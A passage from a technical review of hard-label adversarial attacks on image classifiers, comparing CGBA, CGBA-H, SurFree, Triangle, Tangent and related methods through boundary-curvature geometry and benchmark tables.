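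SurFree also used low frequencies, with a reduction factor of 2, which Reza and colleagues call its default. By their formula, a factor of 2 keeps a quarter of the values, whereas Maho and colleagues' default keeps half. To compare the two attacks on equal terms, Reza and colleagues also ran both at five reduction factors, on 100 images with ResNet-50. The table lists the median distances.

| Reduction factor | SurFree, 1,000 queries | CGBA, 1,000 | SurFree, 10,000 | CGBA, 10,000 |
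|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 8.93 | 10.49 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 8.44 | 7.02 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 9.88 | 5.29 | 1.71 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 9.29 | 4.72 | 1.73 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 10.42 | 4.81 | 1.71 | 1.41 |

At a factor of 4/3, which leaves about 85,000 dimensions, SurFree was ahead after 1,000 queries. CGBA improved rapidly as the space shrank further, but SurFree did not. With 10,000 queries, CGBA did worse when the space was too small, presumably because the space no longer contained the directions CGBA needed to finish reducing the perturbation.

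It is unclear why only CGBA benefits. Fewer dimensions make the estimate of the normal more accurate, but they should also bring a random direction closer to the normal, by the same factor if the boundary is flat. Something in SurFree's design, such as the way it shapes its directions after the source image, may cancel the gain, but the test does not show what. SurFree's medians at a factor of 2 also need caution, because they match the main test's to two decimals at all four reported query budgets and so may come from the 1,000 images there instead of these 100.

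The CIFAR-10 tests avoid this problem because Reza and colleagues ran every attack on all 3,072 values of each image. They tested a PreActResNet-18 and a 40-layer wide residual network (WRN-40) on 1,000 images each.

| Network | Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | GeoDA | SurFree | CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 1,000 | 0.531 | 2.410 | 0.428 | 0.409 |
| | 5,000 | 0.203 | 1.526 | 0.204 | 0.184 |
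| | 20,000 | 0.140 | 1.116 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| WRN-40 | 1,000 | 0.739 | 3.241 | 0.493 | 0.498 |
| | 5,000 | 0.206 | 1.677 | 0.187 | 0.167 |
| | 20,000 | 0.123 | 1.162 | 0.119 | 0.115 |

CGBA's lead over SurFree is much smaller here. It was about 10% after 5,000 queries and 3% to 4% after 20,000. After 1,000 queries, SurFree was slightly ahead on WRN-40. The small gap at 20,000 queries is weak evidence either way, because three of the four attacks had probably come close to the smallest possible adversarial change. The two attacks were also nearly level at 1,000 queries, and that result is more informative because the distances were still falling quickly.

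GeoDA did far worse than the other attacks on CIFAR-10. On PreActResNet-18, its distance after 20,000 queries was about eight times HopSkipJumpAttack's. Noise in the estimated normal is unlikely to be the only reason, since the number of queries was several times the number of dimensions.

Reza and colleagues also compared the two search paths on 1,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they estimated the normal at the first boundary point with up to 500 probes, then ran a semicircular search and a normal-ray search from the same estimate. Both searches improved with more probes, and the semicircular search gave a clearly smaller median distance throughout.

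This is the cleanest evidence for the semicircle, because only the path differed. However, it covers only the first round, and the flat-boundary formula does not predict the result. The first direction is random, so it has almost no alignment for the semicircle to preserve, and with a few hundred probes the two searches should end at nearly the same distance. The large difference suggests that the boundary is noticeably curved between the starting point and the source.

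### Does estimating the normal pay?

Maho and colleagues argued against estimating the normal because they observed that changing the number of probes per round did not change how quickly HopSkipJumpAttack converged. SurFree reduces the number of probes to zero.

Reza and colleagues say that CGBA's results "refute this claim". For ImageNet with low-frequency probes and at least 1,000 queries, the results do favour estimating the normal by a wide margin. The earlier benchmark by Maho and colleagues also favours it for large query budgets, since QEBA, which estimates normals, overtook SurFree after about 3,750 queries.

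"Refute" is too strong, though, because SurFree's advantage in its own benchmark was clearest in the first 750 queries, and Reza and colleagues list medians only from 1,000 queries onward. At 1,000 queries, SurFree matched CGBA on CIFAR-10 and beat it in the largest of the five search spaces on ImageNet.

The two attacks differ in more than their choice of plane. SurFree initially limits its test angles to at most 30 degrees, stops its binary search much earlier and uses the source image to shape its directions. Running CGBA with a random v and no other change would isolate the estimate's contribution, but Reza and colleagues do not report such a test.

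The flat-boundary formula suggests why the two attacks can perform similarly. On average, an estimate from B probes makes c² up to about 0.64·B times as large as a random direction in the same space does. A plane chosen with 30 probes is therefore as useful as up to about 19 random ones, and which attack does better depends on how many queries the attacker needs to try those 19.

Later researchers disagree about whether estimating the normal is worth the queries. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, a 2025 paper, calls CGBA and CGBA-H the state of the art in decision-based attacks, and Sun kept CGBA's estimator unchanged while adding a new search path. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* criticizes attacks of this family because they typically need many queries to approximate normals. Its method instead flips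 the signs of whole groups of pixel changes. That approach suits the l∞ distance, where the best change often moves every value by the same amount, so its success there does not settle whether estimating normals is worthwhile for l2.

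## What happens to the search when the boundary is curved?

On a flat boundary, a semicircular search reduces the distance whenever the plane contains part of the true normal and the attacker searches the right half of the circle. On a curved boundary, the result depends on which way the boundary bends. If the curvature κ is negative, the boundary bends away from the source, so the adversarial region bulges towards the source. If κ is positive, the boundary curves around the source like the inside of a bowl.

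### A boundary that bends away from the source

To show why they prefer the semicircle, Reza and colleagues compare it with the normal-ray search on a parabola. The source is at (0, 0) in the search plane, and the boundary is

y = x²/(4p) + h.

Everything above the curve is adversarial, so the nearest boundary point is the tip at (0, h). The adversarial region narrows as p decreases. The attacker knows the normal exactly.

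If p is infinite, the boundary is flat and both searches reach the tip in one round. At the other extreme, the line from the source to x_b only grazes the parabola. This happens where the slope of the curve, x/(2p), equals the slope of the line, y/x, which gives

x_b = (2√(ph), 2h).

For p = h, this point is (2h, 2h). The line to it rises at 45 degrees, and the distance r is 2.83h.

The normal at x_b is perpendicular to the grazing line, so the normal ray leaves the source along y = −x. Substituting this into the parabola gives (x + 2h)² = 0. The ray therefore grazes the curve at (−2h, 2h), the mirror image of x_b and just as far from the source. The next round leads back to (2h, 2h), so the attack alternates between the two points forever.

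If the grazing line is steeper than 45 degrees, the normal ray misses the adversarial region. Seen from the source, the region lies between two grazing lines. The normal ray is at a right angle to one of them, so it falls outside the region if the angle between the two lines is less than 90 degrees.

The semicircle does much better from the same starting point. Its circle has the equation x² + y² = 2h(x + y). Inserting the parabola and dividing out the known crossing at x = 2h leaves, with z = x/h,

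z³ + 2z² + 20z + 8 = 0.

The only real solution is z = −0.414. The new boundary point is about (−0.41h, 1.04h), at a distance of 1.12h. One round reduces the distance by 60%, to 12% above the minimum. Reza and colleagues also solved the equations numerically for grazing and flatter parabolas in four directions between 30 and 80 degrees. The semicircular search did better in every case, and at 60 and 80 degrees the search along the normal ray found no boundary point once p fell below a certain value.

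This analysis does not cover boundaries that curl around the source, or the radial search, which also starts with an adversarial endpoint and so cannot miss the region.

### The crossing may be the point the attacker already has

Reza and colleagues conclude that the semicircular search is guaranteed to find the next boundary point whatever the curvature, and Khine and colleagues repeat the claim. They argue that the equation for the crossings has real coefficients and even degree, so one real solution implies another. A simpler argument works for any shape of boundary. The semicircle is a continuous path with an adversarial point at one end and the source at the other, so the label must change somewhere along it.

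However, the label may change right at x_b (algebraically, the two solutions may coincide). The search then returns x_b and makes no progress, even if other boundary points are much closer. A short calculation with a round region shows how this can happen.

Suppose the non-adversarial region is a ball of radius R, and the source is at distance d from its centre. The nearest boundary point is at distance R − d from the source. The farthest, called the far pole, is on the opposite side of the centre, at distance r = R + d. If the attacker's current boundary point x_b is the far pole, its semicircle has radius r/2, which is smaller than R. The full circle touches the ball's surface from the inside at x_b and otherwise lies inside the ball, so every point on the semicircle except x_b is non-adversarial.

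With R = 6 and d = 4, the attacker is stuck at distance 10 even though a boundary point lies at distance 2. Choosing another plane does not help, because every plane through the source and the far pole also contains the centre and gives the same cross-section. The normal-ray and radial searches also return the far pole.

Because the source is inside the ball, R is between r/2 and r, so κr is between 1 and 2. At a point where ψ is zero, there are closer boundary points nearby as soon as κr exceeds 1. But the semicircle has a curvature of 2/r, so near x_b it reaches the adversarial side only if κr exceeds 2. When κr is between 1 and 2, a semicircular search from such a point misses the closer boundary points nearby.

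### Why the attack rarely stays stuck

The stall at the far pole is unstable. Suppose the attacker starts one degree away from it, as seen from the centre of the ball, and knows the exact normal in every round. The distances from the source are then as follows.

| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle from the far pole | 1.0° | 5.0° | 24.6° | 95.0° | 159.2° | 175.8° |
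| Distance from the source | 10.00 | 9.99 | 9.78 | 6.91 | 2.67 | 2.03 |

Near the pole, each round multiplies the angle by (R + d)/(R − d), which is 5 here. A search along the exact normal ray would multiply it by only (R + d)/R, or 1.67.

An estimated normal is less effective because the search plane is not the best one. If c, the cosine between the perpendicular parts of the estimated and the true normal, is positive, the factor in this example is √(1 + 24c²), or about 1.8 for c = 0.3. If c is negative, the attacker searches the wrong half of the circle and stays where it is.

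Even an attacker at the far pole would probably escape it. The exact normal there would point along the line from the source and would not define a search plane, but noise in the estimated normal supplies one. The binary search also leaves x_b slightly beyond the boundary. If the gap is 0.0001, CGBA's tolerance, the first 0.4 degrees of the semicircle are adversarial in every plane. The next search ends there, slightly off the pole, and later rounds can move farther from it.

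The main drawback is therefore the number of queries, since the first rounds near the pole hardly reduce the distance. This calculation assumes a perfectly round region. In a real valley with uneven walls, an attack could also get stuck in a local minimum, where small sideways moves do not reduce the distance.

### CGBA-H stops halfway along the arc

When the adversarial region is narrow, the semicircle may enter it at x_b, pass the part closest to the source and leave through the opposite wall. The binary search then finds that wall. On the parabola above, the search ended to the left of the tip.

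Reza and colleagues designed CGBA-H for this case. It estimates the normal and chooses the plane as CGBA does. Let θ be the angle between the estimated normal and the direction from the source to x_b. The attacker queries the points on the semicircle at θ/2, θ/4, θ/8, and so on, stopping at the first adversarial point. It then does a radial search from that point back to the source.

The table compares one round of each search using exact normals. The flat boundary is the one from the earlier example, with the source at (0, 0), the boundary at height 6 and x_b at (8, 6). Distances are given as multiples of h, the smallest possible distance. The CGBA-H column and the last row are new calculations.

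| Boundary | Start | Normal ray | CGBA | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Parabola, p = h | 2.83 | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Parabola, p = h/3 | 2.31 | misses | 1.35 | 1.10 |

CGBA-H does better on the parabolas and worse on the flat boundary, where the best point is at the full angle ψ and CGBA-H turns only half as far.

CGBA-H is closely related to HopSkipJumpAttack. In its first round, HopSkipJumpAttack steps a distance r from x_b along the estimated normal. The sum of two vectors of equal length points halfway between them, so this step also lands at angle θ/2, at twice the distance of CGBA-H's first candidate. If both points are adversarial and the line between them stays in the adversarial region, the two radial searches find the same boundary point. The attacks differ in later rounds, where HopSkipJumpAttack takes shorter steps relative to r, and in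 what they do when the first candidate fails.

### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack has to stay inside the region of one class, so the adversarial region is usually narrow. Reza and colleagues ran targeted attacks in 2023 on 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images per network. Each attack started from an image of the target class and used a radial search to find the first boundary point. The table lists the median l2 distances on ResNet-50. AHA, the Adaptive History-driven Attack from 2021, is a random search that biases its proposals towards the average of earlier queries.

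| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 64.27 | 34.58 | 17.68 | 7.99 |
| AHA | 56.55 | 23.04 | 11.46 | 8.23 |
| CGBA | 78.99 | 41.71 | 17.26 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 56.01 | 21.83 | 9.47 | 4.03 |

CGBA was the worst of the four at 1,000 queries but had passed HopSkipJumpAttack by 10,000 and AHA by 15,000. CGBA-H was ahead at every budget, although its lead over AHA was negligible at first. AHA is a fairer comparison than HopSkipJumpAttack because it also searched a reduced space. In a separate test with 100 pairs, AHA and CGBA-H were about level at 1,000 queries for all five sizes of search space. By 10,000, CGBA-H was ahead in every space except the smallest.

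The choice between CGBA and CGBA-H matters much less in untargeted attacks. On ResNet-50, CGBA-H's median was slightly smaller after 1,000 queries (5.78 against 6.03), and CGBA's was slightly smaller after 20,000 (0.59 against 0.62).

The CIFAR-10 results fit the same pattern. CGBA-H led clearly at 1,000 queries, with a median of 2.69 on the wide residual network, compared with 4.03 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 6.22 for CGBA. By 20,000 queries, CGBA was slightly ahead, at 0.231 against 0.238. Reza and colleagues suggest that with only ten classes, each class occupies a wider part of the search plane.

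A 2025 rerun in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, also on 1,000 ImageNet pairs and ResNet-50, gave similar medians for CGBA (80.7 after 1,000 queries and 6.6 after 20,000) and CGBA-H (58.8 and 4.2). The other two attacks behaved differently. AHA had a lower median than CGBA-H up to 10,000 queries, where the medians were 8.6 and 10.2. HopSkipJumpAttack's median fell only from 86.8 to 79.6 over the whole run, and on VGG-16 it was the same at 5,000 and 20,000 queries. Since Chen and colleagues and Reza and colleagues both reached about 8 to 11 with HopSkipJumpAttack after 20,000 queries, a problem with the rerun's settings or implementation seems more likely than a failure of the attack.

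According to the paper, CGBA-H also depends on chance and does not explore again once it is trapped in a narrow region. Its result then depends heavily on the shape of the nearby boundary.

A better starting point can save many queries. Reza and colleagues suggest choosing among 50 images of the target class instead of taking one at random. The attacker finds the boundary in the direction of the first image. For each further image, it queries the point in that image's direction at the shortest boundary distance found so far, and does a binary search only if that point is adversarial. This cut the distance to the first boundary point from about 85 to less than 55, for about 110 extra queries. CGBA-H needed roughly 1,000 queries to get that close from a random image. The attacker needs 50 suitable images to use this method, which Reza and colleagues note would also help other targeted attacks.

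### Why a target region looks narrow from far away

Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary in the first search plane for five untargeted and five targeted attacks, using 400 probes to estimate each normal. The boundaries were nearly straight in the untargeted attacks, but in the targeted attacks the adversarial region was a narrow strip or wedge with strongly curved edges.

One reason is the number of classes. In an untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier, the adversarial region consists of 999 classes, and the borders between them are not part of the adversarial boundary. In a targeted attack, the region is a single class, bordered by other classes.

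Distance is another reason, because the effect of a bend on the search depends on κr, the ratio of the perturbation size to the bend's radius. A bend of radius 20 is sharp for an attacker at distance 80 (κr = 4) and gentle for one at distance 4 (κr = 0.2). The source stays fixed during an attack, but the search plane changes. Early planes cut the target region only far from the source, and later planes contain closer parts of it. If a plane cuts the region in a disc of radius 20, the disc spans 23 degrees as seen from the source when its nearest point is 80 away, and 113 degrees when its nearest point is 4 away.

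This explains how CGBA can catch up late in a targeted attack without the boundary itself becoming any smoother.

### Estimating the curvature during an attack

Sun (2025) measured curvature using labels alone. After CGBA's semicircular search, the attacker has two boundary points in the plane: x_b and a new point at an angle γ from it, as seen from the source. Sun assumes that the boundary between them is an arc of a circle, but its radius is unknown. Each possible radius gives a different closest point to the source, and together these points form a curve from the new boundary point to the source. With ρ for the distance divided by r, the curve satisfies

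(tan γ cos θ − sin θ) ρ² − ρ tan γ + sin θ = 0, for θ between 0 and γ.

One end of the curve is adversarial and the other is not, so a second binary search finds a crossing, which becomes the next boundary point. Its angle gives the radius of the arc. SurFree's optional interpolation also fits a curve to known boundary points, but Sun's method searches along all the possible closest points instead of computing one. In both parabola examples above, this search would end within half a percent of the minimum.

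Sun measured 50 pairs of images for each kind of attack and grouped the results by distance from the source. The ImageNet values below are κr, converted from the logarithms Sun reports.

| Distance from the source | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| 10 to 20 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 20 to 30 | 19 | 0.7 |
| 30 to 40 | 26 | 0.4 |

In targeted attacks, κr falls as the attack approaches the source, as Reza and colleagues expected. Dividing the midpoint of each distance range by κr gives the boundary's radius of curvature, which is about 1.3 or 1.4 in the three outer ranges and 0.5 in the innermost. The boundary therefore looks flatter near the source only because r is smaller, not because the boundary becomes smoother.

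The κr values also match the attack results. On ImageNet, κr is still about 9 close to the source, and CGBA-H was still ahead of CGBA after 20,000 queries. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, κr falls to 0.2 at distances below 1, and CGBA ended up slightly ahead of CGBA-H.

The absolute values are less reliable. A circle through two points cannot have a radius smaller than half the distance between them, so κr cannot exceed 2/sin γ. A value of 26 is only possible if the two points are less than 8% of r apart. High values therefore come from rounds in which the attack moved very little, and the estimate cannot fully separate a sharp bend from a short step. The method also considers only arcs that bulge towards the source, so it would measure a boundary that curves around the source as nearly flat.

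The choice of plane matters too. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Sun found that κr fell from about 6 to 4.4 when the initial number of probes rose from 10 to 40. With the standard 30 probes it was 4.5, while the main measurement for the same range of distances was 0.5. Sun does not discuss this difference, which may arise because the separate test drew its probes only from low frequencies and so searched different planes.

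Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The boundary of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet at folds. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the boundary bends exactly where one unit switches between its two states. Curvature at a single point is therefore not a useful idea for these networks. Their measured curvature is an average over the distance between two boundary points, and it can change with that distance.

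### An attack that uses the estimate

Sun's Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack (CDBA) adds the curved search to CGBA. A full second search in every round would take too many queries, so the attacker first runs the semicircular search coarsely, to a thousand times the final tolerance. It then queries one point on the new curve, at the same distance from the source as the non-adversarial end of the remaining interval. If this point is adversarial, the boundary bends enough to make the curved search worthwhile. If not, the attacker finishes the semicircular search.

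Sun also found that following the curve exactly could lead to a local minimum and make later rounds less effective. A setting α therefore controls how far the attacker turns from the angle γ towards the angle on the curve. The attacker turns all the way at α = 1 and three quarters of the way at α = 0.75.

The table gives the mean distance in targeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 pairs of ImageNet images.

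| Attack | 250 queries | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA | 96.93 | 94.11 | 91.63 | 89.05 |
| CGBA-H | 82.78 | 74.13 | 68.60 | 63.91 |
| CDBA, α = 1 | 81.72 | 73.86 | 68.37 | 64.23 |
| CDBA, α = 0.75 | 82.25 | 73.85 | 67.69 | 62.78 |

After 1,000 queries, the better version of CDBA was less than 2% ahead of CGBA-H. Sun gives no margin of error for these means, and with 100 pairs such a small difference could be due to chance. Nearly all of CDBA's improvement over CGBA comes from stopping partway along the arc, which CGBA-H already does. The test ends at 1,000 queries, so it doesn't show whether the curved search helps with more queries.

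### Measuring curvature from inside the network

Researchers with full access to a network can compute the boundary's curvature from the network's second derivatives, as Fawzi and colleagues did in 2017. In the few directions where the boundary curved, they found more negative curvature than positive, meaning that it tended to bend away from the image. Different images shared some of these directions. The boundary curved strongly along directions computed from 100 training images, even near images not used in the calculation.

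In a later, more detailed study, Paiton and colleagues argued that earlier curvature formulas were wrong. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every curvature equals one divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, a formula from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, one of Fawzi's co-authors, had a mean error of about 150. The formula projects onto the boundary without first scaling the gradient to length 1, and the same projection appears in the 2017 paper.

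A 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues scales the gradient, and its error was only 0.1. For all nine spheres tested, the error equals one divided by the product of the dimension and the radius. The formula would have exactly this error if it got every true curvature right but included one extra zero in the average, for the direction perpendicular to the surface. For an image with thousands of values, the extra zero barely changes the average. The criticism is therefore much more serious for the unscaled formula.

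Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed the right values for their own cases. Their measurements also support the main finding from 2017. They used networks with smooth units, so that second derivatives exist everywhere, and measured curvature around 50 CIFAR-10 test images. Every boundary point curved positively in some directions and negatively in others, but the average tended to be negative for ordinarily trained networks. So near natural images, the boundary resembles the parabola more often than the ball. A ball-like boundary could still trap the search, because a few directions with positive curvature are enough to create a valley.

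The boundary also curved more in the directions where it was closest to the image than in random directions. A random slice can therefore make the boundary look flatter than it is near the smallest adversarial changes.

Adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data, flattened the boundary and moved it farther from the images. The training method affected curvature much more than the network's architecture or accuracy did, although the check on a second, larger architecture used only ten images. Sun's label-only estimates also show this flattening. For ImageNet attacks at distances of 30 to 40, κr was 26 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and between 1.2 and 2.2 for three adversarially trained ones. Sun also concludes that more robust networks have flatter boundaries, but this holds only roughly, since the network with the middle robustness score had the highest curvature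 of the three.

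## Do other paths work better, and must each step return to the boundary?

Two attacks from 2021 choose their next point by a different rule: the Tangent Attack uses a tangent, and the Triangle Attack uses a triangle. Both still pick points on or near the semicircle that SurFree and CGBA search. The larger difference is that the Tangent Attack returns to the boundary after every step, while the Triangle Attack does not.

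### A tangent to a small hemisphere

Ma, Guo and colleagues introduced the Tangent Attack in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021). The attacker estimates the normal at the boundary point x_b and constructs a hemisphere of radius R centred on x_b, with its flat side on the boundary and its dome in the adversarial region. In the plane that contains the source and the normal, the attacker draws a line from the source tangent to the dome. A radial search from the tangent point gives the next boundary point. On a flat boundary, no other point of the hemisphere leads to a boundary crossing closer to the source. For curved boundaries, a second version replaces the hemisphere with a semi-ellipsoid.

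In the example with the source at (0, 0), the boundary at height 6 and x_b at (8, 6), a hemisphere of radius 2 leads to a boundary point at distance 8.02 from the source. HopSkipJumpAttack, stepping the same length along the normal, would end at distance 8.49.

A tangent meets the radius at a right angle, so the source, the point of contact and x_b form a right-angled triangle. By Thales's theorem, the point of contact lies on the semicircle between the source and x_b, at the angle θ with sin θ = R/r. The hemisphere version therefore tries a single point on the semicircle and then searches radially, as CGBA-H does, but chooses the angle differently. With R = 2, the attacker turns 11.5 degrees, while CGBA-H would turn 26.6 degrees and reach a distance of 6.71. With R = 8, the point of contact would be the optimum, but the attacker doesn't know that radius in advance.

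In tests by Xu and colleagues, the tangent helped mainly in targeted attacks with few queries. On Inception-v4 with 1,000 ImageNet images, the mean l2 distance in targeted attacks after 2,000 queries was 62.0 with the tangent and 79.0 with HopSkipJumpAttack. In untargeted attacks, the two methods' distances were nearly equal after 10,000 queries (11.69 and 11.65). Both methods use most of their queries to estimate the normal, so choosing a better line from the same estimate has a limited effect.

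### A triangle with one adjustable angle

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, start from the triangle formed by the source, the current adversarial point and the next candidate. Call the angle at the source β and the angle at the candidate α. By the law of sines, the candidate's distance from the source is

r · sin(α + β) / sin α.

This is shorter than r if β + 2α exceeds 180 degrees. The attacker picks a random low-frequency direction to fix the plane, then tries values of β on both sides of the current direction. The attacker also adjusts α as the attack proceeds.

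If α is 90 degrees, the formula becomes r cos β, which is SurFree's semicircle. A larger α gives a flatter arc closer to the source, and a smaller α gives an arc that bulges outwards. The attack starts at 90 degrees and keeps α between about 84.3 and 95.7 degrees, so the path stays close to the semicircle. At r = 10 and β = 45 degrees, the candidate's distance is 7.78 at the smallest α, 7.07 on the semicircle and 6.36 at the largest α.

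The attacker increases α by 0.01 radians after each adversarial candidate, which makes the next candidate more ambitious, and reduces it by 0.0005 radians after each failure. On average, α therefore grows when more than about one candidate in 21 is adversarial.

Testing a plane takes few queries. The attacker tries the smallest allowed β, usually 11.25 degrees, on each side and abandons the plane if both points fail. If one succeeds, the attacker halves the search interval only twice to look for a larger angle. The resulting point can be well inside the adversarial region, and the attack doesn't move it back to the boundary.

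With 1,000 queries, the Triangle Attack fooled a ResNet-18 on 51.5% of 200 ImageNet images using a root-mean-square change of at most 0.01 per value (an l2 distance of 3.9). SurFree did so on 36.0% and GeoDA on 30.5%. Much of the Triangle Attack's success came from its low-frequency directions. Its success rate fell to 25.5% when it drew directions from all frequencies and to 3.0% when it worked directly on pixels.

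The attack loses this lead as the number of queries grows. In the same paper's tests with up to 10,000 queries, it never reached 60% at this threshold. It also levelled off in Reza and colleagues' tests, where its median l2 distance on ResNet-50 was about eight times CGBA's after 20,000 queries.

The smallest allowed angle may be part of the reason. On a flat boundary, a candidate is adversarial only if ψ, measured in the search plane, is at least α + β − 90 degrees. Given the limits on both angles, the attack cannot shorten the distance in any plane where ψ is below about 5.6 degrees. The attack uses roughly a tenth of the frequencies, which gives a space of 15,000 dimensions. In a random plane of that space, ψ is typically about half a degree, even when the full angle is still 45 degrees, so the attacker depends on rare directions that lie much closer to the normal. SurFree avoids this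 limit by shrinking its test angles after failures.

### The semicircle in a compressed space

Khine and colleagues kept CGBA's path in their attack of May 2026, Latent Geometric Chords (LGC), but moved it to another space. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and reconstructs it. With E for the encoder, G for the decoder and z_s = E(x_s) for the compressed source, the attacker runs the semicircular search on compressed points z. For each z, it queries the image

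x_s + G(z) − G(z_s),

with pixel values clipped to their allowed range. The attacker adds only the difference between two reconstructions to the source. Errors common to both therefore cancel, and z = z_s gives back the source exactly. A variant, LGC-H, does the same with CGBA-H's path.

Khine and colleagues argue that these differences, which they call chords, can span up to twice as many dimensions as the compressed representation has. That limit applies when both ends of a chord can move. In a single attack, G(z_s) stays fixed, so the possible images form a shifted copy of the decoder's outputs and have no more dimensions than the representation. The semicircle also guarantees a shorter distance only between compressed points, so the distance between the images can still increase.

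The table lists median l2 distances on ImageNet, from 200 images or pairs of images per network. It shows CGBA for untargeted attacks and CGBA-H for targeted ones.

| Task and network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ResNet-50 | CGBA | 19.86 | 9.42 | 5.32 |
| | LGC | 4.54 | 1.99 | 1.77 |
| Untargeted, ViT | CGBA | 10.10 | 2.24 | 1.40 |
| | LGC | 8.85 | 3.45 | 2.88 |
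| Targeted, ResNet-50 | CGBA-H | 74.28 | 60.41 | 50.85 |
| | LGC | 64.21 | 22.19 | 11.16 |
| Targeted, ViT | CGBA-H | 49.71 | 18.28 | 8.46 |
| | LGC | 42.29 | 10.75 | 5.63 |

LGC's large lead on ResNet-50 is doubtful because CGBA and CGBA-H did far worse in that comparison than in other tests. Reza and colleagues measured 1.44 for untargeted CGBA after 5,000 queries. For targeted CGBA-H, they measured about 10 after 10,000 queries, slightly better than LGC's 11.16, and *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* reports a similar result.

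The ViT results are more credible because both baselines roughly match the earlier measurements. They suggest LGC helps in targeted attacks at all three budgets. In untargeted attacks it leads only at first, perhaps because the decoder cannot produce the smallest useful changes.

In the targeted version, if the compressed starting image does not have the target label, Khine and colleagues adjust it with up to 50 steps of gradient descent on a classification loss. They do not say which classifier supplies the gradient. If it is the one under attack, the attacker sees more than labels.

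### When returning to the boundary pays

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether their attack should return to the boundary by adding a binary search towards it after each successful triangle and varying the number of search steps. With 1,000 queries on ResNet-18, the attack succeeded most often with no search steps, and its success rate fell steadily as they added more, especially at the strictest threshold. They conclude that returning to the boundary is probably unnecessary for most decision-based attacks.

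The result makes sense for an attack that rejects a plane after two queries. One of HopSkipJumpAttack's searches on a 224 by 224 image takes 26 queries, enough to reject 13 planes. Skipping the search also leaves the current point some distance inside the adversarial region, which makes the next candidate more likely to succeed.

But the conclusion does not apply to attacks that estimate the normal from labels. Suppose CGBA stopped its search after five halvings of a 45-degree interval at r = 10. The interval would still be 1.4 degrees wide, and the point could lie about 0.2 inside the boundary in the running example. CGBA's probes typically move only 0.0002 towards or away from the boundary, so they would all return the same label and reveal nothing about the normal. The search also uses only a small share of the queries in these attacks, 5% to 6% for HopSkipJumpAttack over a long run.

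Combining the two approaches worked better than the Triangle Attack alone. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues added QEBA's estimates of the normal after the first 2,000 queries, the attack reached 95% success at the strictest threshold within 7,000 queries. The best competing attack took 9,000 queries to reach 92%. Steps that use few queries are useful early, when many directions shorten the distance, and accurate estimates become worth the extra queries later.

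The Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA) of May 2025, from *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks*, divides the work in the same way. It starts from an image of the target class and uses no boundary geometry for the first few hundred queries. A standard filter finds the edges in the target image, and the attacker blends the rest of the image towards the source, assuming that the edges preserve the target label. When this fails, the attacker blends randomly chosen patches in areas where the two images still differ most. After 25 consecutive failures, the attack switches to CGBA-H, which happened after about 600 queries on average on ResNet-50.

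The comparison used l2 distance and 1,000 pairs of ImageNet images. The table lists the medians on ResNet-50.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGBA | 80.7 | 69.0 | 48.7 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| CGBA-H | 58.8 | 39.7 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| AHA | 52.1 | 33.2 | 18.4 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| TEA, then CGBA-H | 41.1 | 29.7 | 18.3 | 8.8 | 4.0 |

The edge-based start gave a clear lead at 1,000 queries, but little of it remained by 20,000. On the ViT, the combination ended slightly behind CGBA-H alone (4.96 against 4.64). A better start seems to save queries without leading to a much better final point.

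### Searching over directions

In ray search, the attacker looks for the direction from the source that minimises g(v), the distance at which points along direction v first become adversarial. Each evaluation of g needs a binary search along the ray to find the boundary, so the method returns to the boundary by definition.

In the running example, g is 6 divided by the cosine of the angle between v and the vertical. At (8, 6), g is 10, and turning v one hundredth of a radian towards the vertical reduces g by about 0.13. The slope of g is zero only when ψ is zero, so ray search and the boundary walks have the same target points.

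The 2018 attack Opt estimates the slope by measuring g in two neighbouring directions. In a large image this needs great precision, because a random turn is almost perpendicular to the useful one. For a 224 by 224 image, the 0.13 shrinks to roughly 0.0003. Its successor, Sign-OPT, determines only whether g increases or decreases. If g(v) is already known, this takes one query. The attacker turns v slightly, keeps the distance at g(v) and checks the label. If the label is adversarial, the boundary is closer in the new direction. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Sign-OPT typically combines 200 such results into one estimate.

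These queries are almost the same as HopSkipJumpAttack's probes, except that they all lie at the same distance from the source. If the attacker overestimates g(v) by more than the turns can change it, every answer is adversarial, so Sign-OPT, like HopSkipJumpAttack, cannot skip the accurate search.

In December 2025, Xu and colleagues added momentum to this method. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a current direction and a second vector that accumulates past updates. In each round, the attacker does the following.

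1. It mixes the two vectors to get a "lookahead" direction and measures g there.
2. It combines one-query answers from several mutually perpendicular turns into a single direction of change.
3. It measures g once more, slightly along that direction, to find the size of the slope.
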